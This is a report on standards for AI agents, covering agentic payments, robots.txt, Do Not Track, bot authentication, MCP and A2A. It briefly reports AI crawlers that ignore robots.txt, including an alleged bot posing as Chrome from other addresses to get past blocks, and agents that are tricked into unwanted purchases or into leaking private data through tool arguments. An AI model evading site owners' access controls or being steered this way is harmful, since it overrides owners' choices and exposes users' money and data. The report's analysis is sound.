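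Card networks and AI companies have the clearest reason to push for adoption. An executive at the payments company ACI Worldwide told Fortune that the networks were in a "land grab" that could keep commerce in their systems for decades. Merchants gain if agents bring them new customers, but Walmart's experience was discouraging. Forrester's *Agentic payments in B2C commerce* found that most merchants with apps inside ChatGPT appear to send buyers to their own websites to pay.

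Demand for signed proof is weakest when the buyer is present, and AP2's specification acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout can often be enough when the user approves the final cart. Signed mandates add the most when the user is away, but few shoppers want agents to buy for them unattended yet. Sataua (2026), in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, cites a survey of British and American fashion shoppers in which only 7 percent would let an AI buy without approval under conditions they had set. ACI Worldwide, which sells payment software and would presumably have preferred a higher number, paid for the survey. Attitudes may change as people get used to agents, and businesses that buy the same supplies every week may be more willing to use them than people choosing clothes.

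### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Existing rules cover some problems. If a thief uses a stolen card number through an agent, the shop usually bears the loss, as with other online fraud, unless the bank has authenticated the buyer. If the shop sends the wrong shoes, Maya can dispute the charge in the usual way.

It is less clear what happens when the agent buys something she did not want. If the purchase was within the limits she signed, the mandates help the shop show that she authorized it, and she may have to rely on the shop's return policy. If the purchase exceeded her limits, one of the parties that should have checked them did not. AP2 specifies how to verify the mandates as evidence in a dispute but leaves it to others to resolve the dispute.

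US consumer rules only partly settle who is liable when an AI agent overspends. For debit cards, a person who gives someone else access to an account is generally liable if the other person spends more than allowed, until the account holder tells the bank that person is no longer authorized. For credit cards, the cardholder's liability depends on whether the other person had actual, implied or apparent authority to use the card. Regulators wrote these rules with relatives and coworkers in mind, and how they apply to software is unsettled.

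In September 2026 Mastercard began offering virtual cards that agents can use without asking before each purchase. Cardholders can cap spending, restrict which shops the agent uses or require their approval for each purchase. Mastercard told Fortune that buyers would have the same protections as in any other card purchase. When Sataua asked who would be responsible if an agent bought something outside its instructions, the company pointed to Verifiable Intent, its record of those instructions, but did not name anyone.

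Murdoch and Anderson warned that a system is unlikely to be secure if one party guards it while another pays for its failures. The company that builds a shopping agent is best placed to make it harder to deceive, but card rules traditionally divide losses among banks, shops and cardholders. The networks could make AI companies bear the cost of purchases outside a user's signed limits, just as they made shops without chip readers bear some fraud losses in 2015. That rule would not cover purchases within those limits that the agent was tricked into making, which no signature can distinguish from the ones the user wanted.

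## Robots.txt and Do Not Track: standards that depend on voluntary compliance

Some web standards only let one party make requests that another is free to ignore, whereas card networks can penalize shops that ignore a security standard. Website owners use robots.txt to ask crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, to leave some pages alone. Do Not Track let people ask websites not to track them across the web. Search engines mostly respected robots.txt for three decades, while most advertising companies ignored Do Not Track.

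### How robots.txt works

In 1994 crawlers were overwhelming the web server of a developer named Martijn Koster, who proposed that site owners post instructions for them in a text file. A newspaper might publish this one at news.example/robots.txt:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The first group of lines is a request that crawlers in general stay out of the drafts folder. The second is a request that GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, stay away from the whole site. A crawler follows the group that names it, and uses the group marked with an asterisk only if no group names it. So if the second group had disallowed only /archive/, GPTBot would have been free to fetch the drafts.

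Koster's convention became a de facto standard within months, but the IETF did not publish it until 2022, as RFC 9309. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, also specifies what a crawler should do when it cannot load the file. If the file does not exist, the crawler may fetch everything, but if the server is failing, it must assume the whole site is off limits.

The rules in robots.txt "are not a form of access authorization", and Koster and colleagues recommend a password or similar barrier for pages that need protection. Listing a folder can even make matters worse, because a newspaper that lists its drafts folder, for example, reveals where the drafts are.

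### Why search engines obeyed

Illyes explains in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* that search engines adopted the convention to help site owners manage server load. Adopting it also served their own interests, because a search engine is only useful if sites let it in. Most owners were glad to let search engines in, because they sent visitors. Search engines lost little by obeying, since owners mostly disallowed pages that nobody would search for. In 1994 there were also few enough crawlers for one person to list them all, so a badly behaved one stood out.

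AI companies offer sites less in return. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) cites Cloudflare's finding that in mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every visitor Anthropic sent back. Search may also be sending fewer visitors. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging agents for access, cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 US adults in March 2025. They clicked a traditional result in 8 percent of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits to those without one, although Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference.

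Site owners responded by restricting AI crawlers in their robots.txt files. Between April 2023 and April 2024, these restrictions grew from almost none to cover more than 5 percent of the text in several large training collections, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. *terms.txt* argues that owners are now using a file meant for stating preferences as if it were a licensing system.

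### What AI crawlers do

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports a test of whether crawlers still comply with robots.txt. Over 40 days, researchers changed the file on their own institution's website and watched 130 bots that identified themselves. One version asked bots to wait 30 seconds between pages, another limited them to certain pages, and a third asked most of them to stay off the site entirely.

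Bots complied less as the rules got stricter. AI search crawlers' compliance scores ranged from 0.895 to 0.348 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the rule, and many of these crawlers rarely checked robots.txt. A high score may therefore be a coincidence, since a bot that visits once an hour meets a 30-second delay whether or not it has read the rule. The researchers allowed for this by comparing each bot with its own behavior under the ordinary file. They could not do the same for bots that pose as people, so the figures probably overstate compliance by AI companies as a whole.

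TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge AI bots, reported that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt rose from 3.3 percent in late 2024 to 13.3 percent in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits if publishers worry about this, and some of the rise may have happened only because more sites had posted prohibitions.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, ran a test in August 2025. It set up new websites that no search engine had listed, barred all bots in their robots.txt files, and asked AI assistants about the sites. ChatGPT read the file and stopped. Perplexity, an AI search company, answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, a program posing as an ordinary Chrome browser fetched the pages from other network addresses. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had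 mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that its assistant fetches pages only when a user's question requires them.

### Is an agent a crawler?

Perplexity's second point has become the standard argument for exempting agents from robots.txt. A person who asks an agent to read a page could have opened it in a browser, and nobody expects a browser to consult robots.txt. Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* argues that looking at one page for a user is very different from copying a site into a huge dataset. It warns that if sites can block any tool between a person and a page, they can also block the screen readers that blind people use. Bandara and colleagues would give an agent the same right of access as the person it represents, and let sites limit how fast it makes requests.

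RFC 9309 does not settle whether robots.txt applies to AI agents. It defines crawlers as "automated clients", which includes agents. But its example is a search engine that follows links from page to page, and an agent fetching one address does not do that.

Companies differ on whether robots.txt applies when an AI system fetches a page for a user. Google tells site owners that its fetchers generally ignore robots.txt when a user triggers them. OpenAI revised its documentation in December 2025 to say that the rules may not apply to pages ChatGPT fetches for a user. Anthropic says that site owners can use robots.txt to stop Claude from fetching pages for users.

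The argument is strong for a tool that opens a page and shows it to its user. It is weaker for a service that reads ten pages and returns a paragraph, because the publishers bear the cost of the requests and may lose the visits that paid for the articles. It matters little to a publisher whether a training crawler or a thousand separate user requests caused the loss. At an April 2026 meeting of the IETF's AI Preferences group, participants also worried that users could get around a site's robots.txt by pasting addresses straight into a model (IETF, *Minutes interim-2026-aipref-01*, 2026).

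### Do Not Track

Do Not Track faced a similar dispute over what a request covered. US consumer groups proposed the idea in 2007, modeled on the national Do Not Call list for telemarketers. After Federal Trade Commission staff endorsed a browser setting in 2010, Firefox added one in 2011, and the other major browsers followed by the end of 2012. A browser with the setting on added the line "DNT: 1" to every request.

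In 2011 the W3C set up a group to decide what a site should do when it received a Do Not Track signal. Privacy advocates wanted companies to stop collecting records of what people read across different sites. Advertising companies were willing to stop using those records to choose ads, but wanted to keep collecting data for purposes such as measuring their ads.

In May 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers objected that the signal would no longer express a user's choice. Roy Fielding, an editor of the specification, agreed and wrote a change that made Apache, then the most popular web server software, ignore the signal from that browser. Apache's developers later withdrew the change. Yahoo also said it would ignore the browser's signal.

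The dispute over defaults exposed a weakness in Do Not Track's design. Most communication standards become more useful as more people adopt them, but each additional person who sent "DNT: 1" made compliance more expensive for advertisers. An advertising company can honor the signal at little cost if 5 percent of visitors opt out of tracking, but it loses much of its business if half do. Companies that refused faced no penalty.

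The main American advertising alliance left the W3C's Do Not Track group in 2013, and Yahoo stopped honoring the signal from any browser in 2014. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 because too few companies had deployed its work. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year because websites could use it to help identify individual browsers. A clearer definition of tracking would not have given advertisers a reason to comply, though it would have removed an excuse for ignoring the signal.

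### The same signal with a law behind it

In October 2020 a group of publishers, browser makers and researchers launched Global Privacy Control. It works in almost the same way as Do Not Track, with the browser adding a line reading "Sec-GPC: 1" to each request. But California law gives residents the right to stop a business from selling or sharing their personal information, and state regulations require businesses to treat the signal as a request to stop. The law also supplied the definition that the W3C group could not agree on.

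California has enforced the rule. In August 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle accusations by the state's attorney general that included ignoring the signal. In September 2025 the state's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for the same reason. That month California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of businesses that appeared not to honor the signal. Such cases are fairly easy to start, because an investigator can send the signal and see which advertising trackers still load.

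The cases also show that businesses were still ignoring the signal years after it became binding, and few people were sending it. A California law signed in October 2025 addresses the second problem by requiring browser makers, from 1 January 2027, to offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal. When the law passed, Chrome, Safari and Edge had no such setting built in. The law leaves it to users to turn the setting on, which avoids the objection advertisers raised against Microsoft.

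### The AI Preferences group

Website owners who object to AI training are in much the same position as people who turned on Do Not Track. In early 2025 the IETF set up the AI Preferences working group to give them a common way to say so. Under its draft, IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), the newspaper could add one line to its robots.txt file:

```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
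```

A newspaper may want to let crawlers fetch every page but ask them not to use the pages to train AI. Ordinary robots.txt cannot express this, because it covers only which pages a named crawler may fetch. The newspaper has to block training crawlers one by one and learn the name of each new one.

The group has struggled with definitions, as the Do Not Track group did. It planned to submit its work in August 2025, then postponed the deadline by a year. By November it was "back to square one" after failing to agree on a final text, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025). In April 2026 participants debated whether "training" should include spam filters, and whether a search engine that translates an excerpt is still doing search. Those polled in the room favored a broad definition of training that covered AI models generally. By August, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*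 (Keller and Thomson, 2026) covered only models used to generate content.

People can at least describe training and search as separate activities. The hardest case is a model that reads a page to answer a question, as many agents do. Keller and Thomson's August draft had no category for this. *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese blog post by AI観測ラボ, explains that by late October the group was working on a category for AI answers, but the discussion remained contentious.

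Keller and Thomson acknowledge that a company that receives the signal "has a choice whether to follow those preferences". The draft takes no position on what to assume when a site has stated no preference.

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would honor a different version, proposed by Kelley in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft that an Anthropic employee submitted to the IETF. A site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group but puts a purpose, such as AI training, where the crawler's name would go. Existing crawlers can read files in this form. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, and the working group had not considered it when the companies made their announcement. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, points out that if site owners edit their files to suit the four companies, the draft will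 become the de facto standard whatever the group decides.

The four companies were able to agree because they chose the easiest issue. Cooper notes that the draft has no equivalent for search, although two of its backers, Google and Microsoft, run almost the whole search market. The signal's effect will also differ slightly between companies. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Google will also apply it to "grounding", in which its Gemini models look up web pages to support an answer. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and limits it to training.

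European rules may supply some of the force that Do Not Track lacked. EU copyright law lets rights holders opt out of commercial data mining in machine-readable form, and most of the largest American and European model makers have signed a code of practice committing them to respect these opt-outs. But violations are much harder to detect than under Global Privacy Control, where an investigator can watch a tracker load, because training happens on the company's own computers, often months after its crawler fetched the page.

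### Signing the request

A site can control access to its content more easily than later use of it, but it first has to know who is asking. A crawler chooses the name it gives, so any scraper can call itself GPTBot or pretend to be Chrome. Another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is developing a way for bots to prove who they are. Its charter, *Web Bot Auth*, covers crawlers and AI agents that visit websites for a user, but not connections between agents.

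Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the protocol. Suppose a company called Helper runs an agent that wants a page from news.example:

1. Helper creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes the public one at an address on its own site, helper.example.
2. The agent's request includes that address and a signature made with the private key. The signature covers the name news.example and the times at which it was created and will expire.
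3. The newspaper's server, or a company that handles its traffic, fetches the public key from helper.example or uses a saved copy.
4. It checks that the signature matches the key, is for news.example and has not expired. Then it applies whatever rule the newspaper has set for Helper, such as admitting the agent, slowing it down, charging it or refusing it.

The signature proves only that the sender holds a key that helper.example publishes. Helper may still be dishonest or use the page in ways the newspaper does not want, and it can abandon the address and come back under a new one. If the agent signs only the site's name, someone who captures the request can reuse the signature for other pages on news.example until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. An agent can sign the specific page as well, but the protocol does not require it.

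A newspaper can use robots.txt to ask crawlers not to fetch its pages, but each crawler's operator decides whether to comply. If bots sign their requests cryptographically, the newspaper can admit a bot called Helper and refuse one that only uses Helper's name. Because the newspaper can then enforce its choice, bots that want its pages have a reason to sign. Visa built its Trusted Agent Protocol on the same method.

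Sites cannot refuse all unsigned requests, because people's browsers do not sign theirs. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, reports that bots make up about 35 percent of its traffic, so refusing every unsigned request would turn away the other 65 percent. A site therefore has to guess which unsigned visitors are bots, for example from how quickly they request pages, and the working group's charter does not cover that problem. A crawler copying a million pages is easy to spot, but an agent that reads three pages for one user looks much like a person, so its operator can often get in without signing.

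### Who decides which agents get in

Most small sites would leave checking signatures and keeping lists of trusted bots to a company such as Cloudflare, which routes more than 16 percent of the world's internet traffic, according to Bandara and colleagues. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default and introduced a system for charging them. Two engineers, one at Cloudflare and one at Google, wrote the Web Bot Auth draft.

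Noble (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued against the protocol in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*. Noble argued that once sites can identify every bot, they can shut out competitors, dissidents and anyone who has not paid, and that large AI companies could afford the fees but researchers, archivists and startups often could not. At a November 2025 meeting in Montreal, several IETF participants questioned whether the group had defined the problem it was solving, and one expected the overall effect on the web to be negative, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025).

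Meunier and Major have a reasonable answer to concerns about the cost of getting an identity. Many sites now recognize bots by their network addresses, and buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge. Under the new protocol, anyone with a web address can publish a key without registering with Cloudflare or making an arrangement with each site. A small archive could prove that a request came from it, which it can hardly do today. The charter also directs the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

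But an archive that proves its identity still needs permission to enter a site. If Cloudflare blocks unknown bots by default, the archive has to persuade Cloudflare, or thousands of site owners who have never changed the setting. Cloudflare had this power before the protocol existed, but the protocol makes it more precise, because a company that can reliably recognize each bot can charge or exclude each one separately.

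*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes identifying bots less precisely. A bot registers with an organization called an anchor, which checks that it meets certain conditions, such as belonging to a registered company. The bot can then prove to a site that the anchor approved it without revealing which bot it is. The site can limit how many requests each approved bot makes, but it cannot single out a competitor's bot. It also cannot block a particular bot that misbehaves, and a bad operator may be able to register several times if registration is cheap.

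The proposal moves the decision to the anchor, and Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that a large company serving many websites might run its own anchor. Such a company could not secretly favor some bots over others on a single customer's site, but it could still refuse to register a bot.

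## The Model Context Protocol: how one company's design became the common standard

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is for services that want AI applications to use them, whereas robots.txt and bot signatures help websites decide which software to keep out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. Within six months OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had announced support for it, and in December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a foundation it had set up with OpenAI and others.

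### How MCP works

A language model only produces output such as text, so an AI application needs extra code to search a company's files or post to Slack. Before MCP, developers usually wrote that code separately for each pairing of application and service. Connecting 5 applications to 20 services this way takes 100 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only one implementation, for a total of 25. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes MCP mainly as a response to the need for so many connectors.

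Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude or a code editor, and it passes information to and from the model. A server is a program that offers a service's tools. A client is the part of the host that talks to one server, so a host connected to three servers runs three clients.

Suppose an employee asks an AI application about the company's travel policy. The host has already fetched a list of tools from the company's file server, with a description of each, and shown it to the model. The model chooses a tool called "search_files" and writes the search terms. The client then sends this message, in the format of the July 2026 version:

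```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_files
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "search_files",
   "arguments": {"query": "travel policy"},
   "_meta": {
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The part in braces uses JSON-RPC, an older format for asking another program to run a function. The "arguments" field holds what the model wrote, and "_meta" holds the protocol version and any optional features the client supports. The lines at the top repeat the tool's name, so a company's network equipment can allow or block particular tools without reading the whole message. The server runs the search and returns the result with the same id number. The host adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model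 answers the employee or calls another tool.

MCP's designers wanted servers to be very easy to build, so they left the difficult work to the host, including asking for the user's consent and enforcing security rules. They also wanted to prevent servers from reading the whole conversation. In this example, the file server receives the words "travel policy" and nothing else the employee has typed. But the model writes the search terms, and someone could trick it into including private information.

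### Why rivals adopted it

Anthropic gave early adopters something they could use immediately. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, the release included free code libraries (software development kits, or SDKs), support in the Claude Desktop app, and ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other systems. A developer who wrote a server for an internal database could use it with Claude the same day, even if no other company adopted MCP.

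MCP was also easy to try. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI tools, explained on launch day that the desktop app ran the servers itself and exchanged messages with them directly, so developers didn't need to host anything on the web or build a login system. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic’s MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025) reported that, according to Anthropic, some integrations took less than an hour.

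OpenAI announced support for MCP in March 2025, although Anthropic was one of its main competitors. Neowin's *Google announces support for Anthropic's MCP standard for Gemini models and SDK* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying "people love MCP", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as calling it "a good protocol". In May, Microsoft (2025) announced support in GitHub, Windows 11 and several other products, and joined the committee that steers MCP.

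Anthropic's chatbot had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so in Katz and Shapiro's model Anthropic stood to gain from compatibility and OpenAI had reason to resist it. OpenAI probably accepted MCP because it connects applications to tools, not users to each other. By supporting it, OpenAI gained access to every server that other people had written for Claude, without directly making any ChatGPT user more likely to leave. The large AI companies were competing mainly on their models, so they could share the connectors.

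In December 2025, Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* reported more than 10,000 active public servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of the Python and TypeScript SDKs. By July 2026, the four main SDKs had close to half a billion monthly downloads, according to the Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026).

Neither figure measures how many people use MCP. Software projects often download their components again each time they run automated tests, so one project that does this 100 times a day adds about 3,000 downloads a month. Server counts vary by source. Around the time Anthropic gave its figure, the official registry listed nearly 2,000 servers and the directory PulseMCP listed more than 6,490, according to Agnost AI, a company that sells services to MCP developers. Many listed servers may have few users, but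 public lists also leave out the servers that companies run internally. Those internal servers make up most of the business use, according to PodRocket's *One Year of MCP*, the summary of a podcast interview with MCP's lead developer and three others.

Better evidence comes from the products that support MCP, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Cursor, and from services that can measure the traffic. Honeycomb, which sells tools for monitoring software, reported in July 2026 that agents made nearly 20 percent of its customers' interactive queries, and it credited MCP.

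The Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, took over MCP in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded it, and each contributed a project. Its top-tier members at launch also included Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft, Cloudflare and Bloomberg, according to Constellation Research's *Agentic AI Foundation launches with MCP, other AI agent standards* (2025).

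### A2A's launch

Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents give work to other agents. Suppose a restaurant uses an agent to buy 50 boxes of plums. The agent reads a supplier's Agent Card, which lists what the supplier's agent can do and how to reach it. The restaurant's agent then sends a request, and the supplier's agent opens a "task" with a status that both sides can follow for minutes or days. The supplier's agent may ask for a delivery date before it continues. When it finishes, it returns a price quote. A2A calls this kind of result an artifact.

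The supplier's agent does not have to reveal its instructions, tools or plans. This suits companies that want to cooperate without sharing how their systems work. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, point out that this also makes it harder to find out what went wrong and who is liable.

Google launched A2A on 9 April 2025 with more than 50 partners, including Salesforce, SAP and PayPal. *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025) presented the protocol as a draft, with a version for everyday business use planned for later that year. The first stable version came out in March 2026.

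A2A offered much less to a company that adopted it alone. A supplier that published an Agent Card gained nothing until a customer had an agent that could read it. A large company could benefit by itself if it already ran agents from several makers and needed them to work together. Ten such agents can form 45 pairs, and each pair might otherwise need its own code. Few companies were in that position in April 2025, whereas almost anyone building an AI application wanted to connect it to data.

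The partner list was an attempt to solve this problem by getting many companies to commit at once, one of the six methods Ozment and Schechter described. It helped A2A become the leading protocol of its kind. IBM merged its similar Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025. But endorsing A2A required little of a partner, and more than a dozen of the partners were consultancies and other service firms, which could support the launch without having an agent of their own to connect.

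Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, and in August 2026 the protocol moved to another part of that organization, the Agentic AI Foundation. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organizations back the protocol and that companies use it in supply chains and financial services, but gives no figures for that use. Its most concrete example is Huawei, which has made A2A the protocol between Celia, the assistant in its phones' operating system, and agents inside apps. Because Huawei controls the operating system, a developer who wants Celia to pass tasks to an app has good reason to support A2A even if no other company uses it.

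The two launches are hard to compare directly because MCP came out more than four months earlier and solved a more common problem. A2A might have spread slowly even if Google had shipped a finished product with it.

### AGENTS.md, a file name that tools agreed on

OpenAI's contribution to the foundation was AGENTS.md, a plain text file that developers put in a software project for coding agents to read. For example:

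```
Run the tests before you commit a change.
Do not edit anything in the "generated" folder.
Ask before you add a new dependency.
```

AGENTS.md is closer to a convention than a protocol. It involves no messages between programs and has no required fields, so the makers of coding tools only had to agree on the file's name. Developers were already writing such files, but under different names for different tools, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code. A developer benefits from the file as soon as one coding agent reads it, and a tool maker can support it with almost no work.

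Xiong and colleagues overstate the power of AGENTS.md when they describe it as a light form of governance that limits what an agent may do once it has access to tools. A model reads the file along with the rest of its input and may misunderstand or fail to follow an instruction. A developer who needs to protect the "generated" folder should make it read-only.

### A protocol that kept changing

Despite MCP's growing installed base, its maintainers replaced large parts of it after Anthropic's competitors had adopted it.

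| Version | Main additions | Main removals |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Tools, data sources and prompt templates | |
| March 2025 | New transport for remote servers, batching, authorization | First remote transport deprecated |
| June 2025 | Servers can ask the user for information | Batching |
| November 2025 | Experimental support for long-running tasks | |
| July 2026 | Formal system of optional extensions | Sessions removed, three features deprecated |

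A transport is how messages travel between client and server. The first one for remote servers lasted four months before the Model Context Protocol's changelog for March 2025 announced a replacement. The same version introduced batching, which let a client send several requests in one message. The maintainers removed batching three months later because they saw "no compelling use case", although some users disagreed, according to Speakeasy's *MCP release notes*.

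The July 2026 version made the largest change. Until then, a client began with a handshake, and the server could reply with a session number for the client to include in every later request. This caused trouble for busy services that ran several copies of a server, because either each client's requests had to keep going to the copy that had issued its number, or all the copies had to share a record of the numbers.

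The new version dropped the handshake and the session number. Each message now carries everything the server needs, so any copy of the server can answer it. A server that has to remember something such as a shopping basket gives the model a basket number, and the model includes it in later calls. The Model Context Protocol's preview of the release (2026) argues that this often works better than hidden sessions because the model can see the number and use it with other tools.

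In a related change, servers may now ask a user for something only while they are handling a request from that user's application. Earlier versions only recommended this. The rule prevents a server from requesting a password when nobody has asked it to do anything.

Long-running tasks moved out of the core protocol into an extension, an optional feature with its own version number, because use in real products had shown that the first design needed rework. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also lists three deprecated features, which still work but which new products should not use. One of them, Sampling, let a server use the host's model. A server that summarized documents, for example, could use the model the user was already paying for. Now its developer has to arrange and pay for a model separately. *MCP 2026-07-28*, a commentary by the software company noze, describes this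 as the most serious of the three losses.

The changes were expensive for companies that had built on sessions, including the advertising companies described in PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear*. The maintainers have promised that such breaks will be rare. They adopted MCP's first formal policy for removing features, which guarantees at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. They also now require a proposed change to the standard to have a matching test in MCP's conformance suite before it becomes final, so developers can check whether a product follows the change. FIPA never reached that stage, and GOSIP's testing standard was still a proposal after the purchasing rule took effect.

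### Who decides

Anyone can propose a change to MCP. A group of engineers called Core Maintainers meets every two weeks to vote on proposals. Under a schedule announced in November 2026, the group will publish a new version each March and September. MCP's governance rules let the Lead Maintainers veto any decision and appoint or remove Core Maintainers. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to these rules, and the changes need approval from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and a Linux Foundation company.

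MCP's two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work at Anthropic. Soria Parra invented the protocol with a colleague. The project's April 2026 maintainer update announced Delimarsky's promotion and the appointment of Clare Liguori, an AWS engineer, as a Core Maintainer. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is also a Core Maintainer. The rules give seats to individuals and reserve none for companies, so a company can't buy a seat, but no competitor of Anthropic is guaranteed one either.

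When Anthropic gave MCP away, it announced that the project's decision-making process would not change, so the transfer reduced Anthropic's influence less than the phrase "neutral foundation" might suggest. The transfer did place the project under the Linux Foundation's legal rules, and the specification has an open license, so other companies could copy it and develop their own version if Anthropic's employees misused the veto. Those companies would have to persuade thousands of server owners to follow them, so they would need a serious grievance to try.

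This concentration of authority helps anyone who hopes to steer agents through a protocol. MCP's maintainers could remove a feature after three months, whereas OSI's delegates had to settle disagreements by adding options. The official SDKs also give the maintainers influence over what developers build. The four main SDKs supported the July 2026 version on the day it came out, and a developer who updates gets much of the new design without writing it. But unlike ARPANET's managers, the maintainers cannot disconnect anyone who stays on an old version.

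### Design or convenience

MCP looks like a successful case of steering. Anthropic published it before there was a common way to connect models to tools, and chose a design in which the host sits between the model and every server. That design has lasted through five versions and industry-wide adoption. The maintainers have also tightened rules after adoption, including those on requests to users.

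A less flattering explanation for MCP's spread is that it gave adopters what they already wanted. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, the companies whose support mattered most, all make hosts, and MCP leaves hosts in control, an arrangement these companies would probably have chosen themselves. Developers wanted a quick way to connect a model to their data, and MCP came with working code. The July 2026 version removed sessions largely because developers had been asking for the change.

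The history of Sampling supports this second view. Servers had to send their requests through the host, so the host kept authority over how they used its model. Xiong and colleagues consider the feature especially important for that reason. The maintainers nevertheless deprecated it and advised developers to have their servers contact AI companies directly, which hides the requests from the host.

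Anthropic's design decided the format, and a different format could have given servers more access to users' conversations. But MCP's maintainers have not yet shown that they can get powerful adopters to accept a rule that goes against the adopters' own interests.

### Context cost and the command line

Some developers complain that MCP fills up the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. If a host connects to 10 servers with 20 tools each, and each tool's description takes 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), loading all the descriptions means the model has to process 60,000 tokens before it gets to the user's question. This costs money and can make it harder for the model to pick the right tool.

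Anthropic now lets Claude search for tools when it needs them. The protocol's July 2026 version also lets hosts store a server's tool list for a set time, and it recommends that servers always send the list in the same order so that a model needs less computation to process it repeatedly. These measures reduce processing, but the model still needs a description of each tool.

Other developers think coding agents often don't need MCP. An agent that can run commands in a terminal can use the command-line programs that people already use, such as Git, which models have learned well from their training data. If the agent hasn't learned a command, it can load only the part of the program's help text that it needs.

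This works best on a developer's own computer. A chat application on a phone has no terminal, and few companies would want a customer's agent to run commands on their machines. MCP also makes control easier, because a company can allow "search_files" and block "delete_files" by name, while a single terminal command can do almost anything the user's account permits. But an agent that also has a terminal can delete the files with a command, so the MCP rule protects them only if the terminal is restricted too.

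## Authorization in the Model Context Protocol: what a late security layer achieved

A company that lets agents search its files needs to know whom each agent is working for. The first Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, published in 2024, left authentication and authorization (deciding what each user or program may do) out of the core protocol and let clients and servers make their own arrangements. The maintainers added rules four months later and have tightened them three times since, but many servers on the internet still accept requests from anyone.

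### Why the first version had no rules

MCP began as a way to connect an AI application to programs on the same computer, through a direct connection called stdio. Nobody else on the internet can reach a server connected this way, and the server already runs with the user's permissions, so a login would protect very little. If the server needs a password for an outside service, it can read one from the computer's settings. The authorization rules still exempt these local servers.

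The first version also allowed remote servers, which clients reach over the web. The missing authorization rules mattered for these because anyone who found a server's address could use its tools, unless the owner had built some protection.

### Four rounds of rules

In March 2025 the maintainers adopted OAuth, the web's usual system for letting a program use a person's account at another service without their password. The user logs in to the service and approves the program's access. The program then receives an access token, a string of characters that it sends with each request to the service.

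With OAuth, developers usually register their programs by hand with each login service. This doesn't suit the Model Context Protocol (MCP), because a client may have to connect to a server its developer has never heard of. MCP's March 2025 specification therefore recommended "dynamic client registration", in which the client registers itself automatically. One reason the maintainers gave was that manual registration would create friction for users.

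The June 2025 version of MCP separated servers from the login services that issue tokens. Parecki (2025), an editor in the IETF's OAuth group who took part in the discussions, explained that servers no longer had to handle logins or issue tokens themselves, so a company could connect a server to the login system its employees already used. According to its changelog, the version also required clients to name the server they wanted a token for, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens meant for others.

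In November 2025 the protocol's maintainers changed how clients register, making automatic registration a fallback. The maker of a client now publishes a short file about it on the web, and the file's address serves as the client's identity. The proposal for this change argued that a login service could then decide whether to trust a client based on the domain that hosts its file.

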